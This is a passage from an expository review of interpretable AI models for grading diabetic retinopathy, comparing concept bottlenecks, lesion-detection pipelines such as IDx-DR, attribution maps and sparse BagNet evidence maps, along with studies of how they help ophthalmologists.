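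Whether corrections remain safe in such a model is another matter. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average error after the corrections and R_∅ is the error before them. Positive values mean that the corrections made the model worse. If one counts misgraded images as the error, the full correction by Storås and Sundgaard had a harm of about 1 percentage point, since the error rose from 45.0% to 46.0%.

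Researchers had proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. The side channel must contain everything about the answer that the concepts lack, and information about each concept must stay in its own unit. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can still cause arbitrarily large harm when the first condition holds almost perfectly and the second holds exactly.

For example, suppose a model often misses faint hemorrhages, and its side channel has learned to add one point of severity to eyes that have them. The total is right as long as the hemorrhage unit stays at 0. When a doctor corrects the unit to 1, the side channel still adds its point, so the model counts the hemorrhages twice.

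In experiments by Verghese and colleagues, harm was more common when the concept set was less complete. Training a model to do well after all concepts are corrected reduced the harm in that case, but didn't reliably prevent it when only some were corrected. Partial correction is the realistic case, since a busy doctor will check one or two lesions. They therefore added a penalty for every correction that increases the error, and the two training goals together substantially reduced the harm. Nobody appears to have tried this on a retinal bottleneck yet, although the incomplete lesion lists make it an obvious candidate.

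Doctors can also correct the concepts of a network that has no bottleneck. Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, fine-tuned ordinary chest X-ray networks to allow this. These networks responded to corrections as well as bottleneck models did and performed better. The method makes use of a doctor's knowledge, but without a bottleneck there is no guarantee that the original grade depended on the lesions.

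### Lesion patterns without names

*Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bottleneck but uses no lesion labels. Its network learns prototypes (typical local patterns) from grades alone. Training lowers the responses of "lesion" prototypes in eyes of grade 0 and raises them in eyes of grade 2 or higher. It does neither for grade 1 eyes because their microaneurysms may be too small for the network's feature grid, even with input images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

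Each of the 14 lesion prototypes gets a presence score x_k between 0 and 1. The model adds these up with positive weights w_k and a scale α, and compares the total with a threshold θ_r for each step between grades:

z = α · Σ w_k · x_k

P(grade above r) = σ(z − θ_r)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. Since z is a plain sum, one can see how much each prototype contributed to the grade, and no information reaches the grade by another route.

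Zhang and colleagues trained their model on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, using each of the six as the test set in turn. They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large errors count more than small ones. Their model averaged 0.761, compared with 0.710 for an ordinary network with the same image backbone and 0.725 for the best competing method. A strict bottleneck can therefore work well on photographs from new sources, although the six-lesion model's performance collapsed. FGADR was again the hardest dataset, with a kappa of 0.551.

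The presence scores still don't count lesions across the whole retina. Each score averages a prototype's 16 strongest responses on the fine grid, or its 8 strongest on the coarse one. Once a prototype responds fully at 16 locations, more hemorrhages can't raise its fine-grid score, and the score doesn't depend on which quadrants the hemorrhages occupy.

Zhang and colleagues compared the prototypes' responses with lesion outlines and found that they align. Removing prototypes also affected the grades. But the prototypes have no names, so a doctor has to infer what each one represents from where it responds. Because grades are the only training labels, the network could also learn to treat laser scars, which appear in treated eyes but not in healthy ones, as lesions.

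## What is gained by detecting lesions first and grading from the detections?

A doctor usually can't tell from a bottleneck model's hemorrhage score where the hemorrhages are or how many the eye has. In a detect-then-grade pipeline, separate detectors mark each lesion in the photograph, and a rule or a small classifier computes the grade from the number, area and position of the marks. Researchers train the detectors on annotated lesions, usually without grades. Doctors can then check each mark against the photograph, and the grading step can use the counts and quadrants that yes-or-no labels leave out.

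### From marks to a grade

A pipeline could apply the international scale in four steps:

1. A segmenter, a network that classifies every pixel, marks the pixels that probably belong to a hemorrhage.
2. The software counts each connected patch of marked pixels as one hemorrhage.
3. It finds the optic disc and the fovea, the center of the macula, and uses them to divide the retina. Lepetit-Aimon, Boucher and colleagues (2024), in *MAPLES-DR*, describe the usual method: a line through both separates the upper half from the lower, and a vertical line through the fovea separates the side near the temple from the side near the nose.
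4. It counts the hemorrhages in each quadrant and applies the criteria, together with any detections of venous beading, IRMA and signs of proliferative disease.

*RetiJev* (2026), a paper on decision models for eye care, describes an example patient. The table shows the patient's findings and the grades that follow from them. Neither eye has IRMA, new vessels or vitreous hemorrhage.

| Eye | Upper temporal | Upper nasal | Lower temporal | Lower nasal | All hemorrhages | Venous beading | Grade |
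|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 30 | 24 | 34 | 100 | None | 2 |
| Left | 13 | 5 | 18 | 11 | 47 | Three quadrants | 3 |

The right eye has 100 hemorrhages but stays at grade 2 because its upper temporal quadrant has only 12. The left eye has fewer than half as many hemorrhages but gets grade 3 because of the beading. With such a pipeline, a doctor can see what would change the grade. Nine more hemorrhages in the upper temporal quadrant would move the right eye to grade 3. But so would nine specks of dust that the detector mistook for hemorrhages, and a pipeline without a beading detector would give the left eye grade 2.

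Researchers can also change an explicit grading rule without retraining the detectors. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues had ophthalmologists regrade 198 photographs from the Messidor collection using Canadian screening guidelines. Moderate disease now required at least four hemorrhages, whereas one hemorrhage or five microaneurysms had been enough under the original rule. An eye with two hemorrhages is therefore moderate under the original rule and mild under the new one, although the detections are the same.

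### How accurate are the marks?

Researchers usually compare a segmenter's marks with human outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the segmenter and the annotator each mark 100 pixels and 60 of those pixels overlap, the score is 0.6.

Zhou and colleagues trained nine segmentation methods on half of the FGADR images and tested them on the other half. *HierarchiRetina* (Uddin, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate segmenter for each of four lesion types on images from FGADR, MAPLES-DR and two other datasets. The table gives the results of the Dense U-Net, one of the two best methods on FGADR, next to those of HierarchiRetina.

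| Lesion | Dice, Zhou and colleagues | Dice, Uddin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Hemorrhages | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Hard exudates | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Soft exudates | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| IRMA | 0.65 | no detector |
| Neovascularization | 0.78 | no detector |

The columns are not directly comparable because the test images differ. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues note that the FGADR annotators mostly outlined large clusters of lesions, which are easier to match than single dots. FGADR is also poorly suited to counting lesions, since a cluster of ten hemorrhages forms one patch.

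The Dice score of 0.78 for neovascularization is misleading too. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is low when a segmenter misses lesion pixels or marks healthy ones, was only 0.40 for neovascularization and 0.25 for IRMA. Perhaps the many images without new vessels raised the average Dice score. Zhou and colleagues considered no method satisfactory for microaneurysms, IRMA or neovascularization.

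Microaneurysms are difficult for other segmenters too. *Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (2026) cites a segmenter whose area under the precision-recall curve was 90% for hard exudates on IDRiD but 12% for microaneurysms on DDR. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) also found the best overlap for exudates and the worst for microaneurysms, and attributes this ranking to lesion size and contrast.

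A pipeline that counts lesions needs to find each one, but its outlines can be rough. HierarchiRetina found 41.2% of the individual hemorrhages, and 44.5% of its hemorrhage marks were correct, meaning that the overlap between the mark and the outlined lesion was at least 30% of their combined area. It therefore made about 93% as many marks as there were hemorrhages (0.412 ÷ 0.445). A pipeline can thus report a nearly correct count even when more than half of its marks are wrong.

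Uddin and colleagues tested each segmenter only on images that contained the lesion it segments, so their results don't include false alarms in healthy eyes. A single such false alarm, if it is a microaneurysm, changes the grade from 0 to 1.

The human outlines also have limits. For MAPLES-DR, a network first marked possible lesions and ophthalmologists corrected them. They erased more than half of the marked hemorrhage area and 40% of the microaneurysm area, partly because the team had set the network to mark too much. Yet about three quarters of the lesion pixels in the final outlines came directly from the network, so a new segmenter that matches these outlines is partly matching an older one. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues add that only a dye photograph can separate microaneurysms from dot hemorrhages with certainty, and that distinction decides between grades 1 and 2.

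### Does the grade depend on the marks?

In the system by delaPava and colleagues, a final classifier decides whether the eye has retinopathy from the predicted presence of each type of lesion, but the system does not mark lesions on the image. It infers their presence from a grading network's features, so the design is closer to a bottleneck model than to a true detection pipeline, and leakage is possible. The best AUC was 0.90 for soft exudates and 0.80 for venous beading, and the classifier with the best AUC for beading found 60% of the images with beading.

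On Messidor-2, the system reached an AUC of 0.948 for retinopathy, with 88.6% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity. The grading network that supplied its features reached 0.782 when used directly, and the best image network in the comparison reached 0.960. The improvement over 0.782 may come as much from the new lesion labels for 3,209 images as from grading through lesions.

The final classifier also doesn't follow the international scale. The test set has 499 more images with microaneurysms than with a retinopathy label. A rule that classified every image with microaneurysms as diseased would produce at least 499 false positives among the 1,312 images without that label, limiting its specificity to at most 62%. To reach its 87.5% specificity, the system must classify many images with microaneurysms as healthy.

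The FGADR benchmark gives the clearest evidence that lesion outlines can improve grading. Zhou and colleagues compared a Densenet-121 that used only photographs with two systems that also used predicted lesion masks, which mark the pixels belonging to lesions. On 1,000 photographs, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.768 to 0.848 with one system and 0.843 with the other. The better system correctly graded 89% of severe eyes, up from 73% with photographs alone. The photograph-only network graded 15% of proliferative eyes (nine images) as healthy, while the better system made no such errors.

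Both systems still receive the photograph, however, so the grade does not have to come from the masks. The outlines also give the networks more to learn from during training. Testing whether the finished systems use the masks would require removing or swapping them and measuring the grade again.

Uddin and colleagues did this with HierarchiRetina. Their system has three stages. A screening network looks at the whole photograph and gives apparently healthy eyes grade 0. Segmenters mark four types of lesion and the vessels in the remaining eyes, and a grading network then receives both the photograph and the masks. It combines them as

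combined features = image features + γ × attention(masks, image features)

The number γ starts at 0, and training can increase it if the masks help.

On 58,689 test images, the whole system reached a kappa of 0.804. It found 83.2% of the patients who needed a referral, with a specificity of 94.7%. These are good results, but the masks contributed almost nothing to them. After training, γ was only about 0.01. When Uddin and colleagues blanked the masks for 3,714 validation images, or replaced them with masks from a different eye, kappa changed by at most 0.0003.

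They then retrained the network with γ starting at 0.1 and without the penalty that might have pushed it toward zero. γ stayed at 0.1, but kappa still changed by no more than 0.0002. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the masks help a doctor review the image but do not explain the grade. They suggest the photograph may already supply the lesion evidence. Another possible cause is that, in the formula, the masks only influence which image features the attention step selects and add no lesion measurements of their own.

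The grade could still depend on lesions in the photograph. Uddin and colleagues improved their screening network by using larger images and dropping training distortions that erase small dots. The share of eyes with mild retinopathy that it passed on for grading rose from 53% to 65%, as one would expect if it uses microaneurysms. But it would be using them directly from the photograph rather than through the lesion masks, and it stopped 67% of the test images before any segmenter ran.

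*Clinically Aligned AI for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) uses the stricter design. A version of YOLOv12, an object detection network, outlines the lesions, and classifiers such as a random forest grade the eye from measurements of them. The paper reports state-of-the-art performance on IDRiD, DDR and FGADR. Detectors trained only on the outlines in these datasets still can't detect venous beading, which is one of the grading criteria.

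### The detectors in IDx-DR

IDx-DR, a lesion-based pipeline, was also the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized in any field of medicine. It decides without a doctor whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy or macular edema. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA's first ever clearance*.

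*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's design. One algorithm checks the quality of four photographs, two of each eye. Independent detectors then check for lesions, including microaneurysms, hemorrhages and hard exudates. The microaneurysm detector uses a bank of image filters at several scales, and the others are convolutional networks. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million small image patches. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into the decision.

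In *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset*, Abràmoff and Lou (2016) used deep learning to improve the detectors in an earlier system and left the rest nearly unchanged. On Messidor-2, specificity rose from a range of 56% to 63% to 87.0%, without a significant change in sensitivity.

The pivotal trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialist readers judged the disease from wide-field stereo photographs, which cover more than twice the area that IDx-DR analyzed. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system found 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. IDx, which made the system, funded the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. A contractor held the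 locked system so the company could not alter it during the study.

This is strong evidence that a lesion-based system can screen patients in ordinary clinics. But the trial only measured whether the system's decisions were correct, so it doesn't show whether the detectors marked lesions correctly.

### Slightly altered images

Lesion detectors might also make a system less likely to misgrade adversarial images, which somebody has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If changes too small to affect the visible lesions can reverse a grade, those lesions don't fully explain the grade.

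Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, compared networks that go directly from image to diagnosis with a hybrid that combines lesion detectors. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* describes the method. They started from EyePACS photographs and changed each one in small steps:

new image = image + α × sign(∇L)

Here L is the network's error, ∇L is how the error changes with each pixel, and α is a small number. Each step slightly brightens or darkens every pixel, whichever increases the error. The altered images reduced the image network's accuracy by 45% and the hybrid's by 0.6%. Shah and colleagues concluded that image networks are significantly more susceptible to such changes.

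The comparison favored the hybrid because the researchers created the altered images with another image network, and such changes tend to carry over best to networks that work similarly. A fair test would use a separate set of images altered to target the hybrid itself, but no such test appears to have followed. Several of the nine researchers also had an interest in the result, since three worked at IDx and the pivotal trial's disclosures list two others, Abràmoff and Folk, as shareholders.

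The hybrid's advantage may come partly from differences unrelated to lesions. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and Wetstein (2020) later studied adversarial attacks on medical networks, including networks for eye images. Computer Vision News (2024) reports that design choices such as pretraining on everyday photographs affected how well the networks resisted these attacks.

In one study, grading through lesion-like patterns was also not enough to protect a model from ordinary image damage. When Zhang and colleagues blurred photographs before giving them to their lesion-prototype model, kappa fell by only 0.004, but they had trained the model to respond consistently to damaged images. Without that training, kappa fell by 0.081, compared with 0.053 for an ordinary network.

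### Is the explanation true by construction?

If a rule computes the grade only from the marks, "grade 3 because of beading in three quadrants" correctly describes the computation. Neither a TCAV score nor HierarchiRetina's masks can guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the step from marks to grade, not whether the marks are lesions, which depends on the detectors.

In the IDx-DR trial, specificity was higher in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think younger people's retinas caused more false alarms because their shiny inner surface can look like exudates. Drusen, yellowish deposits common in age-related macular degeneration, may cause similar errors. The system flagged 13 of the 26 people (50%) with drusen or changes in the pigment layer of the retina, compared with 29% of all participants. The group is small, and some may also have had retinopathy. *Multi-Resolution Feature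 Stem for Diabetic Retinopathy lesion segmentation* (2026) warns that soft exudates and reflections from the optic disc can also be confused.

A doctor can catch such mistakes if the software displays the marks. Using detectors that examine small patches also prevents laser scars on one side of the retina from raising the hemorrhage score of a patch on the other side. This can happen in a bottleneck model because its units usually receive the whole photograph.

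Missed lesions are harder to notice, and strict thresholds magnify their effect. Suppose an eye has 25 hemorrhages in each quadrant, and a detector has an 80% chance of finding each one and makes no false marks. It has a 42% chance of marking more than 20 in a given quadrant, but only a 0.42⁴, or about 3%, chance of doing so in all four, so the pipeline would almost always give this severe eye grade 2. A trained classifier could learn that 18 marks in each quadrant usually mean severe disease. That would improve the grade, but the grade would no longer be explained by the criterion that doctors know.

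A system that grades from detected lesions can't use a sign it has no detector for, although its final decision may still be right because other lesions accompany that sign. Flat photographs don't show macular swelling, for example. In the IDx-DR trial, scans showed swelling at the center of the macula in 19 people. The system referred 16 of them, whereas the specialist readers recognized the swelling in only 6 from their stereo photographs. Those 16 referrals must have been based on other signs in the photographs, such as hemorrhages or exudates.

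## Do the image regions behind a grade contain lesions, and does showing them help clinicians?

A network that grades a photograph directly, without a lesion detector, has no marked lesions to show a doctor. Researchers can still find which parts of the photograph its output depended on and check them for lesions. They can estimate each region's contribution after training with an attribution map, or they can use a model that computes its output from local scores, which form an evidence map.

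### How attribution maps work

The simplest attribution map shows the gradient, which is how strongly the output f responds to a tiny change in each pixel value x_i:

R_i = ∂f ÷ ∂x_i

A gradient map can miss important regions when the model's output levels off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the redness x of a spot increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map leaves the spot blank, even though removing the redness would reduce the output to 0.

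Integrated gradients, another method, avoids this by averaging each pixel's gradient over a series of images that lead from a blank image to the photograph. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in value over the series. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second, so the spot gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole output.

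Other methods change the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the photograph. Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network, dropping negative signals, which gives sharper maps. Grad-CAM stops at a late layer with a coarse grid, so its maps are blurry.

### How well do the maps match lesions?

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, compared saliency maps from 14 attribution methods with the lesion outlines in the 81 annotated IDRiD photographs. Their networks took 512 by 512 pixel images and only had to separate eyes with any retinopathy from healthy eyes. They trained five networks of each design and averaged the five maps.

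Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad matched the outlines best, with no significant difference between them. However, Guided Backprop almost always highlighted lesions, whereas SmoothGrad often highlighted vessels and captured fewer lesions. Ayhan and colleagues attribute the similar scores partly to how they processed the maps. They enlarged the highlighted areas until they best fitted all the outlines together, which made the highlights spread far beyond tiny lesions.

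The maps also left out some very large hemorrhages almost entirely, and tended to highlight small lesions such as microaneurysms and hard exudates. This makes sense for the task, because a single microaneurysm is enough to show that an eye isn't healthy. A network that has to tell moderate from severe disease needs more evidence, so these results may not apply to grading.

Networks that gave the same answer could produce different maps. In one photograph, all five networks of the same design correctly detected retinopathy, but only two responded to a soft exudate. The best mapping method also depended on the network's design. Guided Backprop suits networks that set negative activations to zero, and it no longer performed best on EfficientNet, which uses a different activation function.

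Ayhan and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted regions affected the output. They divided each photograph into 64 squares and replaced four at a time with random noise, starting with the squares a map ranked highest. Replacing squares in the order ranked by Guided Backprop lowered the output for "diseased" fastest on average. Ranking them by the doctors' outlines lowered it about as fast, which is good evidence that the regions with lesions affect these networks' output.

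The test was coarse, however, because noise had replaced 40 of the 64 squares by the step at which they compared the methods. Noise also looks nothing like a retina, so the noise itself may have caused some of the drop. Inpainting, which attribution maps can guide step by step, is a less disruptive way to remove a region.

A second experiment used cross-sectional scans of eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal vessels leak fluid into or under the retina. Adding noise over the fluid that doctors had outlined lowered the output at first. After that, following the doctors' ranking lowered the output no more than following a random one, while the rankings from the maps kept lowering it. Ayhan and colleagues conclude that the networks also used the shape of the fovea, which the doctors had not outlined.

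### Where a network responds, and to what

If one network responds to hemorrhages and another to any small dark spot, both produce the same map for a photograph whose only small dark spots are hemorrhages, and that map overlaps perfectly with the doctors' outlines. Distinguishing the networks would require a photograph with other small dark spots, such as dust on the lens. Overlap therefore shows where a network responds, but not whether it responds to color, contrast, an edge or the lesion as a doctor understands it.

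Overlap with lesions also doesn't show how the network uses a region. For the gradient-based methods, Ayhan and colleagues ignored the sign of each value, so an exudate that lowered the output would look the same as one that raised it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had not investigated whether grading networks follow the same scale as human graders. A map that highlights 25 hemorrhages can't show whether the network follows that scale, because the network may not count them or compare the quadrants.

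Some overlap also occurs by chance. In a 512-pixel photograph the round image of the retina covers about 206,000 pixels, and a box 33 pixels wide covers 1,089. If an eye has n small lesions scattered at random, the chance that a random box contains at least one is roughly

1 − e^(−n × 1,089 ÷ 206,000)

The chance that a random box contains a lesion is 19% for an image with 40 lesions and 65% for one with 200. A method can therefore look accurate on badly diseased eyes without responding to lesions, so its score should be compared with that of random boxes.

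### A network that adds up local evidence

Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, built a network whose heatmap is part of the computation. Their sparse BagNet works in four steps:

1. It takes a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels. Most of its filters cover a single pixel instead of a 3 by 3 square, so each position in the last feature layer depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. The patches overlap, and there are roughly 60 in each direction.
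2. At each position (i, j), the network multiplies the features F by weights w and adds them up. This gives a local score for each class c: A_c(i, j) = Σ w_dc · F_d(i, j), where the sum runs over all features d.
3. It averages the local scores over all N × N positions to get the total score for the class: l_c = (1 ÷ N²) × Σ A_c(i, j).
4. It converts the total scores of all classes into probabilities.

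An ordinary network averages the features and then applies the weights. Applying the weights first gives the same result, since both steps are sums, but only that order produces a score for each patch. In a 45-degree photograph, a patch is about 0.9 millimeters wide, which is large enough for a microaneurysm and its surroundings but too small for the whole optic disc.

Suppose a photograph has only four patches, whose scores for "retinopathy" are 6, 0, 0 and −2. Their average is 1, to which the first patch contributes 1.5 and the last −0.5. If the average for "healthy" is 0, the probability of retinopathy is 73%. Setting the first patch's score to 0 lowers the average to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. The model computes its answer from these contributions, so nobody has to estimate them.

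As with patch-based lesion detectors, a distant laser scar or anything else outside a patch can't raise that patch's score. A high score shows that something in those 33 by 33 pixels counted as evidence, but a doctor still has to judge what it was.

Without further constraints, the network gives small positive and negative scores to patches all over the retina. Djoumessi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training error:

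loss = classification error + λ × Σ |A_c(i, j)|

Every nonzero score now adds a penalty, so training keeps it only if it improves the classification enough. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The "dense" BagNet in the table has no penalty. The last column gives the share of patches with positive scores that contained a lesion, according to one ophthalmologist's annotations of 15 test images.

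| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive patches with a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an ordinary network | 94.2% | 0.960 | 81.0% | 99.3% | no patch scores |
| Dense BagNet | 93.6% | 0.957 | 77.9% | 99.1% | 21.9% |
| Sparse BagNet | 92.8% | 0.937 | 75.0% | 100% | 79.1% |

The penalty made the map far more specific to lesions but modestly reduced accuracy. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the highlighted patches that had no annotation, she judged that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. But she knew that the model had flagged them, which may have influenced her.

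Djoumessi and colleagues describe the task as detecting grade 2 or worse, but the test may have also counted mild disease (grade 1) as positive. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with each other only if 26% to 29% of the test images were positive. In the dataset, 27% of images show some retinopathy, while 12% are listed as grade 2 or worse.

### Why the sparse model misses severe disease

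When Djoumessi and colleagues trained the sparse BagNet to predict all five grades, its accuracy was 85.0%, close to the ResNet-50's 86.2%. But it didn't correctly identify any severe (grade 3) eyes, and it classified 95% of them as moderate, along with 70% of proliferative eyes. The researchers suggest that the architecture isn't suited to the larger lesions of late disease.

The penalty must be responsible for much of the failure, because the dense BagNet, which has no penalty, uses patches of the same size and recognized 52% of severe eyes. Severe eyes often have lesions across the whole retina, so scoring them as severe takes many nonzero values. They also made up only 3% of the images, so misclassifying them adds little to the training loss.

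Averaging also ignores where the hemorrhages are. The total grows with the number of patches that contain them, which is useful for grading. But an eye with 25 hemorrhages in each quadrant would get the same total as an eye with 100 spread across three quadrants if the patches looked alike. On the international scale, the first eye has severe retinopathy and the second may have moderate retinopathy.

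Even in the sparse model, only 37% of the nonzero scores in diseased eyes pointed toward disease, and the rest counted as evidence for a healthy eye. A display that boxes only the most suspicious patches is accurate about those patches but leaves out much of what determined the result.

### The model for early retinopathy

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the sparse BagNet to detect retinopathy of any grade, a task that suits it better. They trained it on 34,350 EyePACS photographs and tested it on 6,956 others and ten external datasets.

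On the EyePACS test images, the model's accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.4% for a ResNet-50. Its AUC was 0.904 against 0.935, and its sensitivity was 70.9% against 76.5%, so it missed 29% of the diseased eyes. On the ten external datasets, its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 97.3%, and was higher than the ResNet-50's on five and lower on the other five.

To test the evidence map, Djoumessi and colleagues drew as many as 12 boxes on each photograph, around the patches with the most evidence for disease. They did the same with Guided Backprop maps of the ResNet-50. The table shows the share of boxes that contained an annotated lesion.

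| Dataset | Sparse BagNet | Guided Backprop on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, 65 images | 94.1% | 65.6% |
| DDR | 96.5% | 24.9% |
| DIARETDB1 | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| FGADR | 87.2% | 33.6% |
| IDRiD | 80.4% | 14.0% |
| E-Ophtha | 65.6% | 3.0% |

The figure for E-Ophtha is low because its annotators marked only microaneurysms and exudates, so a box around a hemorrhage counts as a miss.

The sparse BagNet's lead is large, but the results for Guided Backprop are suspiciously poor. Only 14% of its boxes hit a lesion on IDRiD, where Ayhan and colleagues had found it the best of 14 methods. They averaged the maps of five networks and adjusted the highlighted area to fit the outlines, which explains some of the difference. Its score of exactly zero on DIARETDB1 suggests a technical problem, such as maps that peak at the edge of the photograph, because even random boxes would probably hit a few lesions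 in 84 diseased eyes.

For the EyePACS images, Djoumessi and colleagues also report an overall share of 96.0% (confidence interval 94.1% to 97.6%), with 97.0% in moderate eyes and 78.3% in mild ones. These figures imply that only about 5% of the boxes came from mild eyes, although mild eyes made up 20 of the 65 images. The overall share therefore describes moderate disease almost entirely, and 78.3% is the better guide to the early cases that the model is meant to find.

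Two clinicians also looked at 30 eyes that were labelled healthy but that the model had classified as diseased with high confidence. They found that the boxes typically contained microaneurysms, exudates or similar signs, but judged these too few or too slight for a clinical diagnosis. On the international scale, one microaneurysm is enough for grade 1, so some of these eyes may have been mislabelled.

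### Do patch scores stay local when a transformer mixes them?

A BagNet can't relate distant lesions to each other. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, tried to fix this by adding a transformer module between the patch features and the local scores. The module gives each position a weighted mixture of the features in a surrounding window. The network then computes the local scores from these mixtures and averages the scores as before.

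The table gives results for five-grade retinopathy on EyePACS and for six categories of age-related macular degeneration. Kappa measures agreement with human grades.

| Model | Retinopathy: accuracy | Retinopathy: kappa | Macular degeneration: accuracy | Macular degeneration: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 0.815 | 78.2% | 0.899 |
| BagNet | 85.9% | 0.826 | 74.5% | 0.882 |
| BagNet with transformer | 86.0% | 0.838 | 76.8% | 0.895 |
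| BagNet with transformer, sparse | 85.3% | 0.809 | 77.3% | 0.905 |

The transformer helped more with macular degeneration, whose lesions are often larger. For retinopathy, the sparse version agreed slightly less with human grades than a plain BagNet did. Djoumessi and colleagues report that strong sparsity still tended to hide late-stage disease, but that the transformer reduced the problem.

The local scores still add up exactly to the result, so the evidence map remains part of the computation. But a score no longer describes only the patch at its position. Suppose two patches share a window, one with a hemorrhage and a value of 10, the other healthy with a value of 0. If the first position takes 70% of its mixture from the hemorrhage patch and the second position takes 40% from it, their new values are 7 and 4, so the map assigns more than a third of the evidence to healthy retina.

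A patch's score can depend on pixels well outside the patch. The windows are 10 positions wide and the 33-pixel patches start 8 pixels apart, so a window covers 33 + 9 × 8 = 105 pixels. The module also processes a copy of the features at half resolution. If it uses windows of the same size there, a score can depend on a region 33 + 19 × 8 = 185 pixels wide, more than a third of the photograph's width. A laser scar could then affect the score of a hemorrhage several millimeters away.

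In practice, the maps seem to have stayed fairly local. On IDRiD, the sparse hybrid's highlighted patches contained lesions more often than the plain BagNet's. When each model's top-ranked patches were removed, the hybrid's confidence in retinopathy also fell fastest. Neither result shows that a score depends only on its own patch. Testing this directly would require changing one patch and recording which other scores change, and Djoumessi and colleagues report no such test.

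### Do the boxes help doctors?

Djoumessi and colleagues tested the early-retinopathy model with six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience. Three co-authored the study. Each reader judged whether eyes had retinopathy under three conditions: unaided, with the model's prediction and confidence, and with boxes around suspicious patches added to these. Each condition used 60 photographs, 20 each of grades 0, 1 and 2. The researchers chose them so that the model was right about exactly 75%.

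| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate retinopathy | about 78% | about 82% | about 81% |
| Accuracy, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction alone. Adding the boxes raised overall accuracy by another 2.8 percentage points, which was not significant. The gain was 17.5 points for all eyes and 25 points for eyes with mild disease, but the paper's introduction wrongly reports the first figure as a 17.5% improvement for mild disease. For mild eyes, only the version with boxes was significantly more accurate than unaided reading.

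The clearest benefit of the boxes was speed. Readers needed about a quarter less time with them, whereas the prediction alone saved no time. Practice may have contributed to the speedup if everyone completed the conditions in the listed order, although the second condition was no faster than the first. Readers' confidence did not change significantly.

The photographs were unusually hard. Two thirds of the eyes had retinopathy, so a reader who always answered "diseased" would have been 67% accurate, better than the unaided readers. When shown the model's prediction, readers were about as accurate as the model. Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant harm when the model was wrong, but each condition included only 15 such photographs. Their analysis also treated the 360 answers per condition as independent, although each reader gave 60 of them, so the confidence intervals are probably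 too narrow.

The boxes came from the model's own computation, but the study can't show that this is why they helped. Boxes from an attribution map or a lesion detector might save as much time by directing the reader's eye to the right places. Comparing the three kinds of boxes would test the value of an evidence map more directly.

### Heatmaps in eyes with and without disease

An earlier, larger study had more mixed results. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs on the five-grade scale. They worked unaided, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with the chart and an integrated-gradients heatmap.

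The predicted grades alone made readers more accurate. When readers also saw heatmaps, their accuracy rose for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) but fell for patients without it (p = 0.006). Sayres and colleagues found that grades with heatmaps were only as effective as grades alone in most cases.

For detecting moderate or worse disease, sensitivity was 79.4% unaided, 87.5% with grades, and 88.7% with both grades and heatmaps. Specificity was 96.6%, 96.1% and 95.5%, respectively. If these averages are accurate and 100 of 1,000 screened patients have such disease, adding heatmaps to the grades would find about one more of those patients and cause about five more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or absent.

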